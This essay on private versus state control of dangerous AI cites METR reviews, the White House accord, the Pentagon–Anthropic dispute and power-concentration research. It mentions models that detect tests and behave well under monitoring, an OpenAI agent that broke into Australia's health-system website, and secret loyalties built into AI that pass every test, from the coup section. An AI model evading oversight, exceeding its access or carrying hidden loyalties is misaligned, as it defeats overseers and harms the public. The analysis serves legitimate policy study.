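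Expertise is a better argument, but only if companies act on what their experts know. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned managers months before the attack on Hugging Face that they felt nobody was watching the new models closely enough during tests. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

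Competition drives release schedules, but people also cite it as a reason to trust companies. Ball made this case to Yascha Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. He starts with the incentives society already has: markets push companies to develop the technology quickly, and the risk of lawsuits pushes them to build in safeguards. He admits that this will leave gaps, and thinks governments should mostly wait to see what they are. This approach is sensible for harm that a company could pay for. For rare catastrophes too large for a company to pay for, the risk of lawsuits loses most of its effect, while markets still push companies to move quickly.

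Ball also distrusts the state. He asked Mounk's listeners to imagine that the government owned every bank and could see and control all their spending. He thinks people wouldn't have liberty in practice under such a system, and that government ownership of AI would be similar, because people increasingly use AI to think and express themselves. This seems right, and it is a strong objection to nationalising AI but a much weaker one to inspecting it, since governments already inspect banks without owning them. Ball also accepts some light regulation.

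The last argument is that a careful developer is better than a careless one. Amodei has long defended Anthropic this way. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top". A company that shows AI can be built responsibly puts pressure on its competitors to do the same, and the pressure works far better if the company is at the frontier.

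Whether a careful company reduces the risk of catastrophe by developing dangerous AI depends on how it affects other developers. Suppose a careless company creates a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, and a careful one creates 0.2%. If the careful company replaces the careless one, the risk falls to 0.2%. If it competes with the careless company without changing how that company behaves, the total rises to about 1.2%. To keep the total at 1%, it has to bring the careless company's risk down to about 0.8%, and further still if the extra competition makes everyone hurry.

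There is evidence on both sides. Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and by mid-November OpenAI had made a similar arrangement, which is how a race to the top should work. Amodei also lists choices that cost Anthropic money, such as strict filters against biological weapons and a delay in releasing Mythos. Nathan Calvin, whose job includes scrutinising AI companies, lists evidence on the other side, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and the removal of Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei says the company needed the flexibility. That may be true, but a promise to stop matters most when stopping has become expensive, and Anthropic removed this one before then.

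### What METR found

The best public evidence on whether a company manages unlikely but catastrophic risks comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. In August Anthropic published the *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of the dangers from its own models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their makers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its automated filters against chemical and biological misuse that nobody at the company had noticed for eleven months.

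Anthropic's argument for "low" was that its models probably couldn't do much in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway. Multiplying the chances that each claim is wrong can give a very small number. With invented figures, a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 10% chance that it could hide what it was doing and a 20% chance that monitoring would miss it give a 0.1% chance of disaster. But one problem could make several of the claims wrong at once. A model that can detect tests might look safer and less capable than it is, and might also behave well whenever it expects monitoring. If that raised the second figure to 50% and the third to 80%, the chance of disaster would be 2%, twenty times higher. Anthropic listed undetected awareness of testing among the limitations of its argument.

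METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers guessed that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect an increase in risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

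This is only moderately reassuring. If the risk is low because Anthropic's models are limited, that is no credit to those responsible for them, and the risk won't stay low by itself as the models improve. The review was also light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, although it made no redactions.

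Two weeks later METR published a second review, with much fuller access, of the risk that AI will take over AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how close the judgement was. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

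The company chose the threshold, took the measurements and decided which side of the threshold it was on, though being on the wrong side could be costly. This is a problem even if the company acted in good faith. Locke thought people needed government largely because they are poor judges in their own case.

### Guests in the building

Amodei's September essay proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to employees', so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff get this access, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. Anthropic compared the evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which METR,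 Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each examine an agreed area. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

In an early case of redaction, Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely, but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers go faster, which is a real danger if the concern is the speed of AI development. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and broadly what it was. The public therefore has conclusions from an assessor that saw the evidence, but has to take most of them on trust.

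Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already answered no in September. He argued that METR has too few staff, that they are too close to the people they assess, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges some of this. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The October terms partly address these objections, since a company that has publicly given up its veto would embarrass itself by using one, but they don't address the last. A bank can't dismiss its examiner, and the regulator can order the bank to stop what it is doing. METR can say publicly that a model is dangerous, but it can't stop the company from releasing it.

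Even a perfect assessor inside each company might miss a danger that arises from how the companies interact. Parra-Orlandoni (2026) notes in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between* that before the 2008 financial crisis, each large firm had sophisticated models of its own balance sheet. The danger was growing in the links between balance sheets, which no regulator was responsible for monitoring. The pressure AI companies put on one another to move quickly could be a similar risk, and no single company's risk report would show its full extent.

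### An accord without a regulator

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. They committed to internal safety controls, a team to monitor them, an outside auditor and board oversight. These commitments are voluntary, or "morally binding" in a phrase Görgen quotes.

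The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the ones the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form its monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

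The auditors' reports go to that committee, which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained means each company's own board of directors. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone based on them. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but didn't specify any. Foreign governments have no part in the agreement. This matters to them because OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Australia's public health system, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

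A defender of the accord could call it delegation. Governments often let private people do public work, and a state that lacks experts may protect its citizens better by relying on private ones. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, has long let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. That arrangement failed badly with the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. But the government still had authority over Boeing and used it. The agency grounded the aircraft, and Congress tightened the rules for those employees.

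Under the accord, the government doesn't set the standards, read the audits or have any special power to act on them. This looks most like a postponement. It is hard to call it delegation, since an official who delegates a job expects to hear how it went. Abdication isn't quite right either, because the government hasn't promised to leave the companies alone and could turn the commitments into law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering doing so. Whether the postponement counts against the government depends on how long it lasts and what the government does in the meantime.

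A government that relies on promises but lets others make stricter rules is being cautious, perhaps too cautious. The narrower version of premise 3 suggests watching for a government that relies on promises and also stops others from protecting people. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress shows how this could happen. By Mowshowitz's account, it contained some good federal rules but would have overridden a good deal of state law, and he wasn't sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing.

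### The Department of War and its supplier

Sometimes the company that controls an AI system wants to limit its use and the government doesn't. In June 2024 Anthropic agreed to let the US Defense Department use its model Claude for classified work, Ball told Mounk. The contract restricted two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that find and kill people with no human involved. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 and kept both restrictions. That autumn Emil Michael, a senior official at what the administration now calls the Department of War, decided the terms were too onerous.

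Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The order also covers contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Mounk noted that the government normally reserves the supply chain risk label for companies like Huawei, which he described as effectively controlled by the Chinese state.

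Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough grounds to consider Claude's continued use a security risk covered by the law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the full court would probably agree to do so, since it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

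The government's best argument is that a company's restrictions can override democratic decisions. Suppose voters elect a president who promises to defend an ally with autonomous weapons, Congress pays for them, and the courts find them lawful. If the contract for the army's AI forbids this use, a few unelected executives have overruled the voters, Congress and the courts. Christiano's argument about citizens who put their own judgement above everyone else's seems to apply to companies too. The executives who set the next restrictions might also have worse values. People who admire Anthropic's two restrictions might not want a different company to decide which wars the army may fight.

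In Anthropic's defense, refusing to sell something isn't a veto. A firm of pacifist engineers may decline to make missiles, and the army can buy them from another firm. If the public badly needs a product that nobody will supply, the legislature can pass a law compelling companies to supply it, as Congress did for emergencies with the Defense Production Act of 1950. Such a law is public, and voters can punish the legislators who passed it. The department had also agreed to these limits twice, under presidents of both parties.

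"Any lawful use" also permits more than it seems to. Ball explained that the government needs a warrant to tap an American's phone, but can often buy personal data from companies and analyse it. Until recently, the cost of analysts protected most people. If following one person through such data took $20,000 of an analyst's time a year, following a million people would cost $20 billion. If AI agents could do it for $20 a person, it would cost $20 million, without any change in the law. A supplier can reasonably worry about this, but Congress should decide what to do about it. A clause in one company's contract is a poor substitute, since the government can avoid it by changing supplier.

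The department was surely entitled to stop buying Claude. The designation is harder to defend, because a company that expects punishment for insisting on safeguards will insist on fewer of them. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but CCIA, a trade association, also objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

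The dispute also bears on premise 4. The order to remove Claude came ten days after Hegseth's demand. Excluding one supplier is much easier than regulating an industry, but the episode shows that the American government was not powerless over AI companies. It used its power against a company that wanted more restrictions, but seven months later it accepted voluntary promises on catastrophic risk. Michael is now a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the deadlines for those promises.

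### A supplier without rivals

Pacifist engineers at a missile company can't dictate terms to the army, because other companies make missiles too. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) asks what would happen if an AI company had no real competitors. She starts from the premise that we will increasingly need AI to protect us from AI. Only AI can find and repair flaws in software as fast as other AI can exploit them, and AI may also become the only effective defence against AI-driven fraud, propaganda and drones. Armies and police forces would then depend on whoever had the best AI systems.

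The leading companies are now within a few months of one another. But if AI starts to do most AI research, a few months could become an enormous advantage. If the leader is three months ahead and research becomes ten times as fast, its lead would equal thirty months of progress at the old pace, and other companies' systems might be useless for defending anyone against it. Cotra describes two ways the company could use such a lead. It could sell the government AI trained to be loyal to the company, so the state would be relying on something like foreign double agents. Or it could keep its best systems to itself and develop weapons that threaten the army.

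How worried we should be depends on how much research speeds up, as Cotra emphasises. If it becomes about twice as fast, as METR's calculation for Anthropic suggests, a three-month lead is worth six months at the old pace. That would be a good commercial position but far short of military supremacy. A company's offices, data centres and power lines are also on some government's territory, and new weapons have to be made in factories that people can see, so an attentive government could step in early. But research may not stay at that rate, and the government would have to learn about the lead in time to act. At present it would learn about it mainly from the company, or from assessors whose evidence the company can redact.

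Cotra would require companies to sell any model that they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Companies would also need internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training the models otherwise. She prefers these rules to keeping several companies level with each other, because a tighter race leaves less time for safety work and an even balance would be hard to arrange precisely.

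Many people admire Anthropic's decision to delay releasing Mythos, but the first rule would have required the company to sell the model to everyone, hacking skills included, or stop using it. Spreading a capability widely protects people from its owner but exposes them to everyone else, so the rule makes more sense if the main danger is a powerful company than if it is a lone terrorist. The second rule avoids this problem, but a model that obeys the law would not have hindered the surveillance that Ball describes. As Cotra says, both rules need a third party to check that companies comply.

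Private control of dangerous AI becomes harder to justify as it becomes more effective. A company's refusals are ordinary commercial decisions while it has competitors, but they would amount to vetoes if it had none.

### Developers who want limits

The people who run the leading companies don't claim that private control is enough. In September, Amodei called for slower progress and asked governments to help. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

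Limiting the capability of AI models requires a way to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives a 1 in 10 chance to the word that actually comes next, its perplexity is about 10. Models that predict better have lower perplexity. Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on the idea, but he had serious doubts. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. He also argued that under such a limit companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

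It is fair to be suspicious when a leading AI company proposes limiting the pace of development, as Karpf was of Amodei. A limit would protect the leaders' position, and a company gives up nothing by proposing one until somebody accepts. But the proposals are evidence against the strongest case for private control, because the people with the most expertise and the most to gain are asking for restraints that they can't impose alone. A developer that stays outside the agreement gains more the longer the others keep to it. The others could criticise it in public or refuse to do business with it, but they couldn't lawfully shut down its data centre.

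## State control of AI and the danger of too much state power

A government can lawfully shut down a data centre whose owner ignores an agreement that everyone else has accepted, provided the legislature has given it that power. This is the main attraction of the first conclusion, that the state must take control of dangerous AI from private companies. But the conclusion holds only if state control would reduce the risk without creating a danger just as bad. Some kinds of control meet both conditions more easily than others.

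### From disclosure to a ban

Disclosure is the mildest kind of state control. Companies have to tell officials what their models can do and what has gone wrong, as California and New York already require for the worst incidents. Officials who know about a danger can warn hospitals or ask for new laws. But if a company reports that its newest model can help design a virus, a disclosure law doesn't let officials block the model.

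Under a licensing law, companies would need permission before they built the most capable models. In Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'* (2026), Casar complained that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", which usually needs a permit. An AI licence could require secure computers, enough safety staff and a credible plan for containing models during tests. Officials could then act before a dangerous model existed. But they would mostly be judging the company, and a company with excellent staff can still build a model that nobody should use.

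If officials could block a release, as Amodei wants, they could judge the model itself. But this power would come too late to prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. It would also give officials more reason to delay models than to approve them. An official who approves a model that kills people will probably lose her job, but if she delays one that would have found a cure, nobody will know which patients died because of the delay.

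Public ownership would let the state decide what a company builds as well as what it may sell. Banning one narrow class of models could leave companies much freer than nationalising them would, although a ban usually ranks as the most restrictive form of state control because it applies to everybody.

The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September would permanently ban superintelligence and impose several milder controls. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* compares to the penalties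 for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve it.

The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants Congress to act on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but preferred something "more measured".

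The hardest part is deciding what the ban covers. In their summary, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A second definition covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The best models already match skilled people at many kinds of work, so a court might read the first definition as banning products that companies sell now. Fortune describes the bill as covering systems that *exceed* human ability, which would be narrower. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans models with "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. A model that can bluff at poker has that capacity, so the department would have to decide which kinds of deception count, and its decision could close a company.

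The bill corrects the main weakness of a power to block releases, because the department would monitor models at every stage and oversee the removal of abilities such as evading shutdown. If nobody yet knows how to control the most dangerous systems, preventing their development may be the only measure that works. But the bill could prevent it only where American law applies, and Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

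Enforcing a ban could also become more intrusive over time. Bullock and colleagues report that the computing needed for language models to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012. If a forbidden model needed 100,000 chips today and the trend continued, matching its performance would take about 200 chips after six years (nine halvings) and less than one after twelve. Few trends last that long, and a ban would slow this one by stopping companies responsible for much of the progress. Even so, inspectors who at first visit only a few dozen data centres could eventually seek access to everyone's computers.

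### When the owner is also the inspector

Sanders has also proposed public ownership. Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that his June bill would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and put it in a public fund. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. One policy analyst called the idea "nutty", and critics said the tax would drive companies abroad.

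The bill might give the public a fairer share of the profits, but it would also give the government a reason to protect those profits. If a safety rule cut the companies' value by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion, or about $2,000 per American, and voters expecting a cheque might oppose the rule. As an owner with half the votes, the government could make a company slow down. But the pause Sanders proposed in September could well reduce the value of the shares he proposed to acquire in June, and a government that depended on the money would find the pause harder to support.

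The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, is more concerned with the danger than the dividends. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a handful of untrustworthy oligarchs. He says outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud, because they can't see inside them. He also attacks Anthropic's draft bill, under which regulators would block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing $1 billion of damage. Ackerman takes this to mean that Anthropic would permit a model to harm 50 people. That reading is harsh, because the threshold is for blocking a release, and smaller harms could still lead to lawsuits and prosecutions. But he is right to question why a regulator who expected 40 deaths should have to allow the release.

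Ackerman's complaint about secrecy supports giving independent outsiders access to the companies, but it doesn't show that those outsiders should own them. If the danger comes from the models, changing who owns the companies doesn't make the models safer, and a government racing a foreign rival would have its own reasons to hurry.

Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl reactor, ran it and inspected it. Soviet specialists had known for about three years that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reaction, but nobody had properly warned the operators. The United States had a milder version of the same problem from 1954 to 1974, when one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress then gave the two jobs to separate bodies. Nationalising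 the AI companies would combine the two jobs again unless Congress also created an inspector that the government's AI managers couldn't overrule.

### Bostrom's black ball

State control of a few companies would not intrude on most people's lives, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a situation in which such limited control wouldn't be enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks we haven't drawn one yet mainly because we've been lucky.

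Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to explain what he means by luck. Building one takes rare materials and a large industrial effort, so only states have managed it. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anybody could release atomic energy with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Banning those materials would have been nearly impossible, and somebody would always have wanted to destroy a city.

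His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it moves far enough out of what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few will do terrible things. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

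Bostrom favours slowing down the most dangerous technologies, but he doubts that humanity could give up technological progress altogether or change everyone's motives enough to be safe. That leaves two demanding remedies: *preventive policing* good enough to stop any individual or small group from using the black ball, and *global governance* strong enough to solve the most serious problems between states. Policing could stop a lone killer, but it wouldn't help if governments were tempted to strike one another first, or if every country did a little harm that added up to a disaster.

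The police would have to be extremely reliable to stop everyone who would use such a weapon. Suppose one person in 100 million would use one, or 80 people in a world of 8 billion. If the police had a 99% chance of stopping each person, they would have only a 45% chance of stopping all 80 (0.99^80). For a 99% chance of stopping all 80, their chance of missing each person could be no more than about 1 in 8,000.

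Ordinary police forces fall far short of this, so Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI checks the recordings for signs of a forbidden activity, and an official looks at anything suspicious and can send help or the police. Bostrom argues that if the world is vulnerable in this way, there is a strong reason to want these powers, which one would have to weigh against the reasons to fear them. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or that anyone should build the system now.

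AI isn't clearly a black ball of this kind. Training the most capable models still takes large data centres, so a government can monitor the companies that train them without monitoring everyone else. An open-weight model that could guide an amateur through building a lethal virus would be much closer to the battery and the two sheets of glass. Anyone who fears the freedom tag therefore has a reason to support strict control of developers now, while there are still only a few.

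### An argument its author wants someone to answer

Michael Huemer, who thinks that no state has any authority, reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), he looked for the strongest argument against libertarianism and found one he considered hard to answer.

He argues that nearly all technological advances let people produce larger effects at lower cost, and that people can use them for bad ends. If technology keeps advancing, he says, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily, and among 8 billion people, somebody will want to. Upbringing and evolution already make murder and suicide rare, but they can't make them rare enough to prevent this.

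Huemer considers three solutions. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, but this may stop working once there are too many to identify in advance. They could build defences, but destroying things is usually easier than protecting them. Or everyone might have to live under constant monitoring, so that others could step in when somebody tried to end the world. He adds that this would apply "especially" to government officials. He asks readers to suggest a fourth solution.

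Huemer doesn't endorse tyranny. He admits he chose the title partly to attract clicks, and he sees no interesting argument for concentration camps or for forbidding criticism of the government. His argument supports "a pretty intrusive state", and he plainly hopes somebody will refute it. It also fits his view of the leaking lifeboat better than one might expect, because he always allowed enough coercion to keep the boat afloat. He now worries that this may take much more coercion than it used to.

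Huemer also estimates that humanity could produce another 100 trillion lives, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. Shulman and Thornley avoid this kind of calculation because it can justify almost any sacrifice. But Huemer doesn't really need it, because if any of 8 billion people could kill the rest, those already alive would have reason enough to worry.

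The most serious objection came from an anonymous reader, who pointed out that states have historically been the best tool for a small group that wanted to ruin whole peoples. The reader considered the state itself an existential risk and argued that we shouldn't reduce one risk by increasing another. Huemer replied that this was "certainly true" but didn't help with the danger from crazy individuals, and that we need a solution to all the risks. The reader answered that there might not be a good solution, and that a strong state could be worse than nothing.

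They could both be right, because the answer depends on how the two risks add up. Suppose individuals create a 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe, and monitoring everyone cuts it to 0.1%. If there is also a 0.2% yearly chance that somebody uses the monitoring system to set up a permanent tyranny, the combined risk falls from 0.5% to about 0.3%. If the chance of tyranny is 0.6%, the combined risk rises to about 0.7%. These totals treat the two outcomes as equally bad, though people might argue that either one is worse. Nobody knows the chance of tyranny, but unlike the number of people who would try to cause a catastrophe, it depends a good deal on who holds the power and who can take it away.

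### What emergencies leave behind

A government may keep some of its new powers after the danger has passed, even if it promised to give them back. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economic historian Robert Higgs found what he called a ratchet in the twentieth-century United States. Government grew quickly in a war or depression and shrank afterwards, but not all the way to where it would have been without the crisis.

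Nationalising AI could leave the state with more power even after the nationalisation ended, as happened with the American railways. The federal government took them over in December 1917 to move troops and supplies. It returned them to their owners in March 1920, but under a new law that gave federal regulators much more control over fares, investment and mergers than they had before the war. Similarly, Congress began making employers withhold income tax from wages in 1943 to pay for the Second World War, and employers still have to do so.

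Higgs thought part of the explanation was that crises change what people believe. People get used to the new powers, officials learn how to use them, and the next government can cite the last emergency as a precedent. He also warned against measuring government only by its spending. Federal spending fell from more than 40% of national output in 1944 to about 11% in 1948, not much above its pre-war share, but a government can keep legal powers that cost very little.

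It is hard to know how much of the growth the crises caused, since governments also grew in countries that had different crises, and voters wanted pensions and roads in peacetime too. Some of the growth that outlasted the crises was worth keeping. Someone who thinks the railways needed regulating, for example, won't see the law that regulated them as a harm done by the war.

Emergency powers taken against a tail risk such as an AI catastrophe might not be rolled back at all, because no event would clearly show that it was time to do so. When the world wars ended, everyone knew it. If twenty years pass without an AI catastrophe, officials can say that the powers worked, and their critics can say that there was never any danger. Those years would be weak evidence for either claim.

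### A state that no longer needs people

Bullock and colleagues describe a narrow corridor between absent and despotic government, and explain why both advocates and opponents of state power have something to fear. In the corridor, the state is strong enough to keep order and provide public goods, and society is strong enough to push back when the state oversteps. A country stays there only if state and society keep growing stronger together. Free institutions aren't self-enforcing, and a new technology can upset the balance even if nobody intends it.

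They think AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, and AI could let them analyse enormous amounts of data about everyone in real time. But it could also give companies and private groups abilities that overwhelm the authorities. The same government could be too weak for the corridor because it can't find out what a developer is testing, and too strong for it because it uses AI to follow every critic. So the state can gain more power over AI companies without pushing the country out of the corridor, as long as citizens also gain more power to check what the state does with it.

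Keeping state power in check may get harder if governments come to depend less on their citizens' work. Some research suggests that factory work helped bring about democracy because large numbers of workers could organise and were hard to suppress. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served human interests largely because they needed people to take part. A state that got most of its revenue by taxing AI profits would need them less. Under the Sanders fund, citizens would receive $1,000 a year from the government's AI shares. They would be better off, but they would have less bargaining power than citizens whose work pays for the government.

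The need for people's cooperation also protects against coups, because a leader who wants to stay in power illegally has to persuade soldiers and civil servants to go along. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. First, leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them. Second, the head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots passed every test and later turned on the government. Third, a few people could keep for themselves the AI that is best at planning, persuasion or cyberattack, and use it to gather power until they could seize the rest. According to the paper, all this could happen even in an established democracy.

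Suppose a president needs 50 officers to carry out an illegal order, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.5% (0.9^50). Real officers influence one another, so the true chance would be higher, but one refusal could still ruin the plan. If copies of a single AI model do the same jobs, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the country's safety depends on that model's training. Training it to refuse illegal orders might make a coup harder than it is now, but anyone who could secretly retrain it could make every copy obey them.

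Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limits held back earlier American presidents, however much legal power they gained, and that AI removes those limits. Rose Hadshar told Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and might not carry over to governments with vast AI workforces. For example, a court that takes a year to hear a case could do little to stop an official who can carry out a plan in a weekend.

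There is some reason to doubt that AI will make rulers so powerful. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that it has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression, although many people expect it to make repression cheaper and more precise. One easily imagined weakness is that a system that learns from what people say in public won't reveal what they think if they praise their ruler out of fear. That would matter less to a ruler with robot soldiers than to one who needs to know whether his army will obey.

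The most specific estimates come from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter on 26 November. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Most of that probability comes from routes involving a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and the leader of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

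The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. If there is a 40% chance that both assumptions hold, they contribute about 9% to the overall probability, before adding anything for other cases. The author also says that the ranges are wide and that the numbers mix gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings. So the figures, like other forecasts about AI, don't deserve much confidence. The argument that governments are the larger danger is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on the figures. It is that a national government has nothing above it comparable to the government above a company.

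That reason counts heavily against nationalisation, since a government that owns the leading AI company can't also be the outsider that stops it from seizing power. Public ownership would bring the president and the company together, which is most of what the second route requires. The first route counts against a ban on AI development, even one meant to keep everyone safe, because if the democracies stopped and an autocracy carried on, the ban could help the autocracy overtake them. Someone who accepts the author's whole account can still support inspecting and licensing developers, because these measures keep the government and the companies separate and don't require anyone to stop developing AI.

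### Limits on a protecting state

Williams thought that a state which rescues people from terror must not become a source of terror itself, and Locke thought that a legislature breaches its trust if it gives anybody absolute power over people's lives. Both would have asked how citizens could take back a power given to the state for their protection.

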